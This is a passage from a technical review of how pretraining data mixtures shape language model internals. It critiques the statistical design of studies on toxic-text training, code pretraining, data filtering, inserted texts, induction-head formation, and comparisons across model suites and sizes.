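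Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. The total rose from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, so the largest amount of 4chan text was 5.6 billion tokens, or about 22% of the total instead of the reported 25%. Li and colleagues also describe the model as having 24 layers with 16 heads each and activations 1,024 numbers wide. A transformer with those dimensions would normally have fewer than half a billion parameters, so the dimensions and the resulting count of 384 heads may be wrong.

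### Heads or runs as the unit of the test

To find out how well the models represent toxicity, Li and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the output of every attention head. They trained each probe to separate toxic from harmless texts in ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements about demographic groups. They used four fifths of 8,960 texts for fitting and the rest for testing.

They then compared the 384 accuracies of a model trained without 4chan text with those of a model trained with 25% 4chan text. The second model's average accuracy was higher (p = 0.0002; 95% confidence interval for the difference 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points), and more of its heads reached high accuracy.

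Li and colleagues don't name their statistical test, but it evidently treats heads as the units, because they compare two models by the distribution of accuracy over heads. The choice of training data, however, applies to a whole run. All the heads in a model share its data, its seed and the activations from earlier layers, so an unusually good seed could raise the accuracy of many heads at once. With 384 heads in each model, the average accuracies are precise, but the gap between them could come from the seed as easily as from the data.

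The result therefore shows that these two models differ, but not whether other models trained on the same two mixtures would differ in the same way. Even if the result is read only as a statement about heads, the interval and the p-value seem to come from different calculations. An interval that narrow puts the difference about seven standard errors from zero, which should give a p-value far below 0.0002.

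Two seeds per mixture are unlikely to settle the question. With two runs on each side, a t-test at the 5% level requires a difference of 4.3 standard errors. A difference of 0.93 points, the middle of the interval, would meet that threshold only if the standard deviation between seeds were below about 0.22 points. A better test would use all 12 existing models, with the average probe accuracy of each run as one data point. If accuracy rose linearly with the share of 4chan text, a linear fit to the 12 points could detect the same difference with a standard deviation of up to about 0.49 points.

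Li and colleagues also counted the toxic tokens among the 50 closest to each model's toxicity direction. They found about 6 for the model trained on C4 alone and 11 for the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

Entanglement in the toy model is calculated by comparing a feature's direction with the directions of all other features. None of these measurements does that, because nobody has a full list of the features in a 1-billion-parameter model. A probe can be very accurate along a direction that overlaps with another feature, so the claim that toxicity is less entangled in the larger models is an extrapolation from the toy model.

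### Steering the finished models

If toxicity has a clearer direction, it should be easier to suppress. Li and colleagues tested this with inference-time intervention, which shifts the activations of selected heads along a chosen direction while the model generates text. They steered 30 heads at three strengths and scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100 with Perspective API, an automatic rating tool. The prompts came from ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of sentence beginnings that tend to elicit toxic continuations. They used the loss on ordinary web text to measure how much the steering damaged the model in general.

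| Steering | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, C4 only | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the C4 model, but with steering it was less toxic. Comparing the two at the same steering strength exaggerates the benefit because medium and strong steering damaged the 4chan model more, so it is fairer to compare them at a similar loss. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a loss of 2.85 and a toxicity of 8.2 on ToxiGen. The C4 model needed strong steering to reach a similar loss (2.88), and its toxicity was still 19.8. On Real Toxicity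 Prompts, the 4chan model scored 14.3 and the C4 model 13.3 at these settings, so the advantage disappeared.

Preference tuning also worked better after training on 4chan text. After direct preference optimisation, the ToxiGen score was 38.9 for the C4 model and 27.5 for the model trained with 10% 4chan text. The difference was much smaller after supervised fine-tuning, with scores of 39.3 and 37.6.

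Steering worked best at 10% 4chan text and less well at higher shares, though still better than in the C4 model. The probes don't explain this pattern very well, since the published comparison is only between 0% and 25%. If steering works because of better probe accuracy, accuracy should also peak near 10%, which could be tested by probing the models at intermediate shares.

### More toxic text or more training

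Because Li and colleagues kept the amount of C4 constant, adding more 4chan text also made training longer. The model with the largest share of 4chan text trained on 28% more tokens than the model with none. Longer training can improve a probe's accuracy whatever the additional text contains. The design therefore rules out a shortage of clean text as the cause of the changes, but it can't separate the effect of toxic content from the effect of additional training.

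An appendix reports a partial check that compares checkpoints with equal numbers of training tokens. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 31.2% without 4chan text, 32.8% with 20% 4chan text and 31.4% with 25%. The paper doesn't report probe accuracy or steering results for these checkpoints, so the check doesn't cover the claims about toxicity.

Additional training is still an unlikely explanation for the steering results on ToxiGen. Under weak steering, the model with 10% 4chan text scored less than half as high as the C4 model. It had trained on only about 2 billion more tokens, and that much extra ordinary web text would be unlikely to cause such a large drop. The argument is weaker for Real Toxicity Prompts, where the gap under weak steering was much smaller (20.1 against 24.8). Steering also became less effective above 10% 4chan text even though training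 kept getting longer, which is further evidence against this explanation. But the 0.93-point difference in probe accuracy is small enough that the longer training could account for much of it.

Attributing the gain to toxicity needs a similar check, because 4chan posts also differ from C4 pages in being short, informal and often political. The models may have gained from reading forum slang of any kind. Training another model with the same amount of text from a politer forum would separate these explanations.

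### Naming what the ingredient replaced

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, handled the amount of training explicitly. They trained models with 374 million parameters on mixtures of C4 and program code, with five seeds per mixture. In their "competitive" setting, the total stays at 132 billion tokens and code replaces natural language. In their "additive" setting, the natural language stays at 132 billion tokens and code comes on top. If code makes up a share m of the data, the additive total is

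N_total = N_language / (1 − m)

A mixture with 50% code therefore has 264 billion tokens. Each additive mixture also has a control corpus with the same total number of tokens, all natural language.

M(x, y) is a measure of a model's internals after training on x tokens of code and y tokens of natural language. A researcher who starts with T tokens of natural language can calculate three different "effects of code".

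| Comparison | Difference | What changes besides the added code |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | M(x, T − x) − M(0, T) | Less natural language |
| Addition | M(x, T) − M(0, T) | Longer training |
| Addition with a control of equal length | M(x, T) − M(0, T + x) | The control has more natural language |

The toxicity experiment made the comparison in the middle row, with 4chan text instead of code. It did not include a model trained on 25.7 billion tokens of C4 alone.

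The comparison with an equal-length control also measures the effect of a replacement, since the control model trains on natural language where the other trains on code. When the number of tokens is fixed, adding one kind of text means removing another, so no experiment can measure the effect of code alone. A claim about the effect of one kind of text therefore has to name what it replaced. For example, code might strengthen induction heads when it replaces news articles, which repeat few phrases, and weaken them when it replaces XML files.

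Petty and colleagues measured only the models' behaviour. Training on a larger share of code improved performance on arithmetic and on tasks with structured output, such as translating sentences into a formal notation. It could worsen performance on tasks that depend on grammar or knowledge of the world.

The length of training can even reverse an effect. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares models trained on raw web text with models trained on filtered versions of it. The filtered text gave a lower loss in small models and short runs, but the raw text gave a lower loss once both the model and the number of training steps were large enough. A conclusion about filtering therefore applies only to the lengths of training the researchers tested.

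If the ingredient being changed is scarce, its data may have to be repeated to fill the token budget, so the amount of repetition changes too. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes a branch experiment that filled a budget of 500 million tokens by repeating a safety corpus of 219 million. A control run with a single pass over the corpus produced most of the same effect.

### Public models trained on other mixtures

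A researcher who can't afford to train new models may find suitable ones in a public collection. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest collection for comparing corpora. It covers 25 corpora and 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds for each combination, for a total of 1,050 models and more than 30,000 checkpoints. Each model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so models of the same size trained on about the same number of tokens, whichever corpus they used.

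Some of the corpora differ in only one ingredient. Dolma 1.7 appears in its original form and in versions without code, without mathematics and code, without Reddit, and without Flan, a collection of instructions. Since the number of tokens stays the same, removing code raises the share of the other sources. Other corpora mix Dolma with DCLM, a more heavily filtered web corpus, with DCLM making up 25%, 50% or 75% of the mix.

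Magnusson and colleagues tested how well small models predict which corpus is best for a larger one. Ranking the corpora by the performance of models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the winner in about 80% of comparisons at 1 billion parameters. They measured performance on ten multiple-choice benchmarks and two programming benchmarks but did not examine the models' internals.

A researcher could still use Magnusson and colleagues' models to test whether code strengthens induction heads, at least when the code replaces other Dolma data. They would compare the highest prefix-matching score in the 1-billion-parameter models trained with and without code. Only this size has three complete runs per corpus, because Magnusson and colleagues stopped the second and third seeds of the smaller models after 25% of the compute.

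Three runs per corpus are still few. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation of benchmark accuracy between seeds was as high as 2 points for some corpora. With that spread, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 1.6 points. If the spread is similar for all 25 corpora, a researcher can estimate it from all 75 runs together, and a difference of about 3.3 points is then significant at the 5% level. But if a researcher tests all 300 pairs of corpora, about 15 would pass by chance even if the corpora had no effect.

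O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) removed a topic from the training data instead of a source. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with Pythia's architecture on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For the filtered models, they removed documents that might teach knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents.

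The filtered models trained for slightly more than one pass over the remaining data so that all models reached 550 billion tokens. In pretraining, repeated documents therefore replaced the biology texts. A version with a weaker filter used the same pretraining data, but in midtraining a classifier checked the documents that the word list had flagged. This version removed 4.96% of midtraining documents and replaced them with flagged documents that the classifier labeled harmless, which kept the amount of scientific text similar.

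The filtered models did poorly on multiple-choice questions about the removed topic, but O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general ability. The filtered models regained little of the knowledge when trained for up to 10,000 more steps on 300 million tokens of related text. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that missing information alone explains this resistance, because rewriting the unfiltered model's weights without changing its outputs could make it relearn the topic more slowly than the filtered model.

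All these measures concern behaviour, but O'Brien and colleagues released the models partly so that others could study how removing data changes a model's mechanisms. Such a study would have to account for the breadth of the filter, since a document with two listed terms may be an ordinary biology text. If a probe for virology did worse in the strongly filtered model, the cause could be the removal of general biology texts rather than dangerous ones.

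Filters can also remove less than they seem to. *Under the Influence* (2026) compares models trained on full corpora with models trained on copies filtered to remove passages that support certain facts. The filtering lowered accuracy on those facts by only 3.2 to 3.7 points. The models may have learned many of the facts from passages that the filter missed, or guessed the answers. So a small difference between the full and filtered models is not good evidence that the removed ingredient has little influence.

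### Randomising the insertions within a run

The Hubble models avoid some of the trouble with seeds because the texts a model trains on are chosen at random. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained eight main models, one for each combination of two sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two training lengths (100 and 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the data. The standard models trained on ordinary web text, and the others trained on web text with book passages, invented biographies, chats and benchmark questions inserted.

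They randomly assigned most texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Before that, they deleted the 7,540 web documents that matched any of these texts, so that the counts would be correct. They placed each copy between two documents in an existing training sequence and cut the sequence back to its normal length, which removed a small piece of web text. The insertions total 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the shorter training run, so neither the amount of training nor the rest of the mixture changes noticeably.

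In this design, a text is a valid unit of analysis because each text was randomly assigned a number of copies, whereas nobody assigned data to individual attention heads in the toxicity experiment. Comparing texts within a single Hubble model can therefore show that more copies cause stronger memorisation in that model. For a measure of the whole model, such as the strength of its induction heads, there is still only one standard run and one altered run for each model size and length of training.

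Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies led to weaker memorisation in the 500-billion-token runs. They also trained six 1-billion-parameter models with all insertions in one half or one quarter of the run. When the insertions came only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them. When they came only in the last quarter, it had memorised more than the model with insertions throughout. Packing the copies into one quarter also brings them closer together, so this last difference may not be due to timing alone. But the first-quarter and last-quarter runs have the same spacing, and comparing them also supports the conclusion that later insertions are memorised better.

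Their evaluations use the model's loss, its choice between given answers and the text it generates, so they too measure only behaviour. But the biographies would also allow a study of internals that ordinary corpora don't. Merullo and colleagues could not show that a fact's frequency causes a linear representation, because common facts also differ from rare ones in other ways. Hubble randomly assigned how often each invented person appears. A researcher could test whether a probe on the activations at a person's name finds their occupation more reliably after 256 copies of their biography than after 4. Testing the probe on people with no copies would show how well it can guess the occupation from the name alone.

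### Repeated word pairs and the formation of induction heads

Few retraining studies measure an internal component in every model, but Tatsuya Aoyama, Ethan Wilcox and Nathan Schneider did so in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. For most experiments, they used a GPT-2 model with two layers, eight heads per layer and 50 million parameters, which is small enough to train many times. They trained each model on 1 billion tokens and recorded the highest prefix-matching score at 30 checkpoints.

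They began with the training settings. They varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences and, separately, the context length from 4 to 2,048 tokens. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed. In the other runs, they estimated when the score began to rise and fitted a formula for the number of training tokens up to that point,

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where B is the batch size and C the context length. If the batch size doubles, the heads begin to form after about 23% fewer updates but 55% more tokens. Model size made no significant difference. Predicted and observed values correlated at 0.986, in a comparison that included Pythia models with up to 7 billion parameters.

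For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, or step 390. Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in most Pythia models soon after 2 billion tokens. Part of the gap exists because the formula estimates when induction heads start to form, not when they are fully formed. The formula could also be off by a factor of two despite the high correlation across such different settings.

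Larger batches also led to weaker heads at the end of training, but for a fixed number of tokens, they also mean fewer updates. With 1 billion tokens and a context of 1,024, a run has about 244,000 updates with batches of 4 and about 1,900 with batches of 512. The heads may be weaker because of the small number of updates rather than some other effect of large batches.

A longer context contains more repeated token pairs, so Aoyama and colleagues kept batch size and context length fixed and selected training texts so that different proportions contained a repeated pair. With more repetition, the score rose more steeply and reached a higher value. The point at which the rise began did not change significantly, though the correlation of −0.64 (p = 0.12) does not rule out an effect. When only 30% of the texts contained a repeated pair, no heads formed.

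These results fit those of Chen and colleagues, who found that induction heads form sooner when the training data contain extra copies of repetitive sequences. A score that rises more steeply from the same starting point also reaches any given threshold sooner.

A drawback of selecting natural texts is that repetitive ones differ from others in subject and style. Aoyama and colleagues therefore generated artificial sequences of 64 tokens from the statistics of real word pairs, which let them set the frequency and reliability of repetition directly. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token. Reliability is the probability that a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. In a text about Mr Dursley, frequency depends on how often "Mr" recurs, and reliability on how often "Dursley" follows it.

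They trained 60 models, one for each combination of ten frequencies and six reliabilities. Heads formed only when the two were high enough together. The fitted boundary, where the predicted score is 0.5, is

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

| Frequency | Reliability needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 |

Reliability matters more than the total amount of repetition. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, but not with a frequency of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.1. In both corpora, 3% of tokens complete a repeated pair, so there are equally many chances to copy correctly, but in the second a head that copied would be wrong 90% of the time.

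The last set of experiments replaced real word-pair statistics with artificial ones. When the next token did not depend on the current one, no heads formed even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, though other measures of copying showed partial effects. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only when the data had both a few very common tokens, as in natural language, and categories of tokens with similar successors.

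This is stronger evidence for a causal claim about model internals than the probe comparison in the toxicity experiment, because the conclusion about frequency and reliability rests on a pattern across 60 whole training runs. A single unusual seed could shift one cell of the grid but is unlikely to move the whole boundary. Aoyama and colleagues also trained two more seeds for each of six combinations of batch size and context length, and the starting points varied little.

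The main limit is that the 60 models differ from ordinary language models. They have two layers and were trained on short sequences without meaning or long-range grammar. The boundary shows what kind of repetition is enough for induction heads to form in models like these, but the exact values could differ for a deeper model trained on real text.

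## Testing whether a finding holds across suites and sizes

An experiment in one suite measures an effect under that suite's recipe. Suppose that removing code from the Pile lowers the highest prefix-matching score in 410-million-parameter Pythia models, with ten seeds on each side. The tokeniser, batch size and learning rate were the same in all 20 runs, so they can't explain the difference, but they may influence how large it is. If z stands for everything in the recipe except the choice under study, the effect is

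Δ(z) = E[M(A, z, S)] − E[M(B, z, S)]

and the experiment gives its value for one z only.

Repeating both sides of the comparison with OLMo's settings gives a second effect, Δ(z′). If the two effects are 0.05 and 0.04, the finding applies beyond Pythia. If they are 0.05 and 0, with enough seeds to rule out chance, some difference between the suites matters, but we can't tell which one from this comparison alone. Published results on filtering have the same problem. Li and colleagues found that toxic text in the training data made toxicity easier to suppress later. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that models learned to refuse requests better when their training data had been filtered. The two studies differ in what the filter removed, model size and the outcome measured, and any of these could explain the contrast.

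Most studies across suites compute one measure on each released model, which is less demanding than repeating an experiment. This comparison shows whether a pattern recurs, but not whether a training choice has the same effect in another suite.

### The order in which models acquire skills

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, found considerable agreement between suites. They wrote 91 small tasks, such as copying a string, translating a word or doing arithmetic. Of these, 38 chain simpler tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" and then "RUNNING". They tested checkpoints covering up to the first trillion tokens of training for models from OLMo-2, Olmo 3 and Pythia, and for LLM360's Amber and Crystal, which each have 7 billion parameters. The models range from 410 million to 13 billion parameters.

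In the main analysis, a task emerges at the first checkpoint where accuracy passes 80%. Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks in each model by when they emerged, then correlated the ranks for every pair of models. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means unrelated orders. The correlations averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying and simple coreference came first, followed by changes of case, word forms and translation, and then the harder combinations.

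Amber and Crystal are the most useful pair for questions about data, because Amber's data are mainly natural language and Crystal's are oriented towards code. Their skill orders correlated at 0.87. The pair can't isolate the effect of the mixture, since the models are separate runs with other differences. Still, agreement is easier to interpret than disagreement, because if the additional code had strongly reordered the skills, some other difference between the models would have had to cancel that effect.

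Model size seems to matter at least as much as the corpus. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 agreed better with Pythia-1.4B (0.92), which was trained on different data, than with the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 (0.72).

Some of the agreement may come from the difficulty of the tasks and not from the order of learning. Liu and colleagues gave all tasks that a model never learned the same place at the end of its ranking. Suppose a share f of the tasks is never learned by either of two models, and the rest emerge in completely unrelated orders. With many tasks, the correlation would still be about

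ρ = f / (f + (1 − f)²/3)

which is 0.57 if a quarter of the tasks remain unlearned and 0.86 if half do. A correlation over only the tasks that both models learn would avoid this problem.

Results under a second definition of emergence support the same conclusion. When Liu and colleagues set the threshold at half of each model's own best accuracy, the average correlation fell to 0.53, and the lowest was 0.09. They argue that this threshold is misleading because a weak model can pass it without being able to do the task. That objection is fair, but the relative threshold also removes most of the shared last place, so we would expect the correlation to fall if that shared place had inflated the original figure. There is good evidence that the same tasks are hard for all these models, but weaker evidence that the models learn the manageable ones in the same order.

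The checkpoints are also too far apart to order the earliest skills. About 20 checkpoints spread over a trillion tokens are roughly 50 billion tokens apart, whereas induction heads in Pythia form after about 2 billion. In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task emerged no earlier than its components, but this test is lenient because tasks that emerge at the same checkpoint count as correctly ordered, and wide spacing makes such ties more likely.

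Liu and colleagues also computed a function vector for each task, which is an average of activations over prompts that the model answered correctly. They then predicted the learning curve of a combined task from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. The predictions explained 67% to 84% of the variance, depending on the model. The relation between vectors and learning curves therefore recurs across suites. However, each prediction used vectors and curves from a single model, so the result doesn't show that one model's internals can predict another's.

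Models with different internals can still behave alike. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared over 1,400 checkpoints of transformers and of two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV. In all three architectures, the models' predictions came to resemble the statistics of progressively longer word sequences as training went on. Mamba and RWKV don't have a transformer's attention heads, so finding the same phases in two models is not evidence that they have the same heads.

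### A shared corpus with different outcomes

Vera Zúñiga provides a counterexample from a census of 17 models. Each chain starts with two random tokens. The model adds its most likely next token, then repeats this step using only the last two tokens. Some chains end in a fixed point, a single token that repeats forever. The score φ is the share of 96 random starts that end this way. Because φ is computed from predictions, it describes the network as a whole and not any particular part.

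Pythia-160M scored 0.432 and GPT-Neo-125M scored 0.052. Both are EleutherAI transformers of similar size, trained on the Pile. Vera Zúñiga chose this comparison in advance and committed to withdrawing the claim if the two models fell into the same class. The table shows that the contrast persisted at other sizes. Its middle column gives the share of chains that end at the model's most common endpoint.

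| Model | Chains with the most common endpoint | φ |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.792 | 0.802 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.453 | 0.458 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.406 | 0.365 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 0.464 | 0.052 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 0.536 | 0.000 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.594 | 0.036 |

In every model except GPT-Neo-125M, the most common endpoint is the line break. Pythia keeps predicting line breaks once it has reached one, while GPT-Neo switches to something else. So φ depends heavily on which token the model predicts after two line breaks. If a third line break drops from the most likely token to the second most likely, φ can fall from 0.4 to almost 0 even though the probabilities hardly change. The gap in φ between the families is real, but it need not reflect a large difference inside the networks.

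The census shows that the corpus and the number of parameters don't determine φ, but it doesn't identify what does. Vera Zúñiga lists the tokeniser, optimiser, data order and training schedule among the differences between the families. The tokeniser is a plausible cause for Pythia and GPT-Neo, because the measure works on tokens and two tokenisers can divide the same line breaks differently.

Changing the data within Pythia made little difference. The two 410-million-parameter models differed by about three starts out of 96, and the line break was the most common endpoint for both. The deduplicated model made a second pass through its data, so Vera Zúñiga doesn't treat this as a clean test of deduplication.

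The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its score, φ, applies only to two-token contexts without a prompt. When the context was extended to the last 16 tokens, φ fell to zero in four of six models, and a nine-token prefix was enough to change a model's class. Among the families trained on the Pile, only Pythia has high scores. Vera Zúñiga reports no significance tests and repeated the census with new starting tokens but not with new training seeds. The PolyPythias runs, which include ten seeds at 160 million parameters, would allow a simple check. If φ varied between 0 and 0.5 across those seeds, the contrast with GPT-Neo-125M could be due to the seed alone.

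### Different heads for the same task

Findings about circuits also differ between suites. Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models of different sizes used similar steps to decide who receives the drink in sentences about John and Mary. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tried a similar task on one model from each of three suites, Pythia, OLMo and the mixture-of-experts OLMoE. Each model uses about 1 billion parameters per token. Xu selected attention heads by where they attend, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured the change in accuracy.

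A different type of head mattered most in each model. Disabling previous-token heads lowered Pythia's accuracy by 82 percentage points, from 90.4%, but raised OLMo's by 6. OLMo depended most on heads that attend to the repeated name, and OLMoE on heads that attend to the correct one. The models also differed in this way on three other tasks.

One random comparison isn't a sufficient control. Disabling the five most important heads in OLMo lowered accuracy by 32 points. In the first control, disabling random heads in the same layers raised accuracy by 5 points, and Xu called the contrast "essentially infinite". Over ten random draws, accuracy fell by 6.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3, so the chosen heads still stand out, but much less than in the first control.

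In this single-author preprint, Xu also reports that the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 preferred the correct name in only 57% of prompts, which is puzzling because researchers first mapped the circuit for this task in that model. The prompts or the code may differ from earlier work in some important way. With one run per suite, differences between suites could come from the seed rather than the data or the architecture.

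Whether two models have "the same" mechanism depends on what has to match. Trott distinguishes five kinds of correspondence: the parts do the same job, develop at a similar time, sit at a similar depth, work with the same other parts, or occupy similar regions of weight space. Two models can match in one respect and not in another. For example, *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that the ability to tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words developed along very similar curves in different seeds of Pythia-14M, but the layer with the most important heads varied.

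### Tracing a skill to its data

Links between training data and skills may also be specific to one suite. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, accepted at the Conference on Language Modeling, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) looked for the training data behind particular skills in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They sorted documents into 576 categories by topic and format, such as literature in a customer-support format, and sampled up to 10,000 documents from each. They used gradients to estimate how strongly each category supported the model's answers on four benchmarks.

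The project page *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026) reports that SocialIQA, a test of everyday social reasoning, drew on a different mix of categories than the other three benchmarks, which tested science reasoning and factual knowledge. Across the 576 categories, SocialIQA's profile correlated with the other profiles at no more than 0.22, while those three correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86.

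To test the estimates, Matlin and colleagues made the finished model unlearn selected documents by training it further to predict them less well. For each of 24 topics, they compared the 200 most influential documents with 1,000 random ones from the same topic. Unlearning the influential documents reduced accuracy on SocialIQA by a median of 1.6 points more than unlearning the random ones, even though there were a fifth as many. On the other benchmarks, the difference was close to zero or slightly reversed.

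Unlearning these documents is not equivalent to deleting them from the training data, because a model that never trained on them might have learned the same skill from others. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes the unlearning test as a test of what happens when the data are deleted, but the test supports the narrower claim that the finished model's social reasoning shares something with what it learned from these documents.

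HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the study's collection of data and models, lists full repetitions of the unlearning test on two other 7-billion-parameter models with public data, Comma and DCLM-Baseline, but reports no results for them. On the project page, Matlin and colleagues mark both as in progress and call generalisation across model families an open question. The procedure might work on another model but produce a different map, with social reasoning drawing on categories other than literature or customer support. The result for Olmo 3 alone is therefore a poor guide to choosing data for another model.

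### From small models to large ones

Most experiments that retrain models and then measure their internals use models with about a billion parameters or fewer. The models had 14 to 160 million parameters in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, 50 million in the main experiments on repeated word pairs, and 1 billion in the experiments on toxic text and on removing the incentive to copy. Whether these findings apply to larger models depends on the quantity measured.

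| Quantity | Sizes compared | Carries over? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens seen before induction heads form | 70 million to 2.8 billion | Mostly, with the same batches | Tigges and colleagues |
| Pace at which linguistic probes improve | 14 to 410 million | Yes | Van der Wal and colleagues |
| Order in which skills emerge | 410 million to 13 billion | Largely, if the threshold is a fixed accuracy | Liu and colleagues |
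| Better of two corpora on benchmarks | 150 million to 1 billion | In about 80% of comparisons | Magnusson and colleagues |
| Strength of previous-token attention | 14 to 410 million | No, it rises earlier, more steeply and higher in larger models | Trott |
| Most harmful number of repeats | 34 to 344 million | No, it falls with size | Chudnovsky and colleagues |
| Co-occurrences typical of a linear representation of a fact | 1 and 7 billion | No, about 4,000 and 1,000 | Merullo and colleagues |

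The quantities that carry over are mostly about timing or rank order, while absolute strengths and thresholds tend to change with size. None of the rows shows that a change in training data has the same effect on a large model's internals as on a small one's. Chen and colleagues come closest. Their deletions and duplications affected induction heads in the same direction at all four model sizes, but the largest model has only 160 million parameters.

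The best argument for extrapolating is that some mechanisms solve a problem every language model has. Text repeats itself, so an induction head, which copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, reduces the loss at any size. Trott considers induction heads a promising case for this reason, and because they match across models in function, timing, relative depth and dependence on previous-token heads. He also found that previous-token attention developed more similarly among larger models than among smaller ones. If this holds more widely, small models may understate how regular large ones are. PolyPythias gives a reason for doubt, since the only two failed runs occurred at 410 million parameters, the largest size tested.

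An effect can reverse as models get larger or train for longer. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, filtering helped only small models and short runs, so an experiment confined to small models would have given the wrong recommendation. Effects can also grow with size. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes models of 34 to 344 million parameters trained with up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose with both the number of copies and the size of the model. The same data may also act as a different treatment in a larger model, if larger models respond to a paraphrase as they would to a duplicate.

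Some skills don't exist in small models, so there is nothing to extrapolate to larger ones. Liu and colleagues left out Pythia models below 410 million parameters because they performed too poorly on the tasks. A researcher can study how data affect induction heads in a 14-million-parameter model, but that model never develops a circuit for multi-step arithmetic to study.

Predicting an effect far beyond the tested sizes is difficult even when the effect changes smoothly. Suppose removing code lowers a head score by 0.06 at 70 million parameters, 0.05 at 160 million and 0.04 at 410 million, each with a standard error of 0.01. A straight line fitted against the logarithm of model size predicts an effect of about 0.002 at 12 billion, with a standard error of 0.035. The effect at 12 billion could plausibly be as large as it was at 70 million, or have the opposite sign. The prediction also assumes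 that the trend stays linear up to 12 billion, which three sizes so close together can't establish.

One comparison at a larger size would help more than many additional small ones. Adding a fourth, equally precise measurement at 2.8 billion parameters would reduce the standard error at 12 billion from 0.035 to 0.014. A researcher who doesn't have the compute for full runs at that size could use branches, which need only a fraction of the training, if the structure being studied forms late enough for a branch to affect it.

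## Comparing successive versions of commercial models

Outsiders can't branch or retrain the commercial models that most people use, so they can only compare one version with the next. The two versions usually differ in many choices, and outsiders can't tell from a single difference in scores how much each one contributed. For example, if the developer has announced better training data and the new version scores higher on some measure, other changes may account for some or all of the improvement.

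### Three changes and one equation

Suppose a developer changes only the training data, the architecture and post-training between versions. Each can be old or new, so there are eight possible models. An internal measure can be compared only between the model with all the old choices and the model with all the new ones. The other six, such as a model with the new data but the old architecture and post-training, are missing.

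The following formula fits any eight values:

M(d, a, p) = M(0, 0, 0) + β_d d + β_a a + β_p p + β_da da + β_dp dp + β_ap ap + β_dap dap

The first three coefficients are the effects of each change on its own. The other four are interactions, meaning the additional effect of making changes together. For example, β_dp is positive if the new post-training works better on a model trained on the new data. Comparing the two versions gives

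M(1, 1, 1) − M(0, 0, 0) = β_d + β_a + β_p + β_da + β_dp + β_ap + β_dap

In a hypothetical case, a probe's accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.58 between two versions. This gives one equation with seven unknown effects, so many combinations of effects fit the result.

| Possible explanation | Data | Architecture | Post-training | Interactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the data matter | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
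| The data do harm | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Data and post-training work only together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

If the data change lowered accuracy, a developer who credits it with the improvement will keep the only change that did harm. If the data and post-training changes improve accuracy only when combined, there is no correct way to divide the credit between them. Whichever change is made second appears responsible for the whole 0.08 gain. Averaging over the two orders assigns 0.04 to each, but that split is only a convention.

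More testing of the same two versions can't separate the effects of the changes. Additional test sentences make the measured values, 0.50 and 0.58, more precise but add no equation. A second measure adds one equation and seven new unknowns. A third version adds another equation, but also the effects of whatever the developer changed that time. Training one more model with only the data changed would give β_d, but six unknowns would remain. With ten changes instead of three, there would be 1,023 unknowns.

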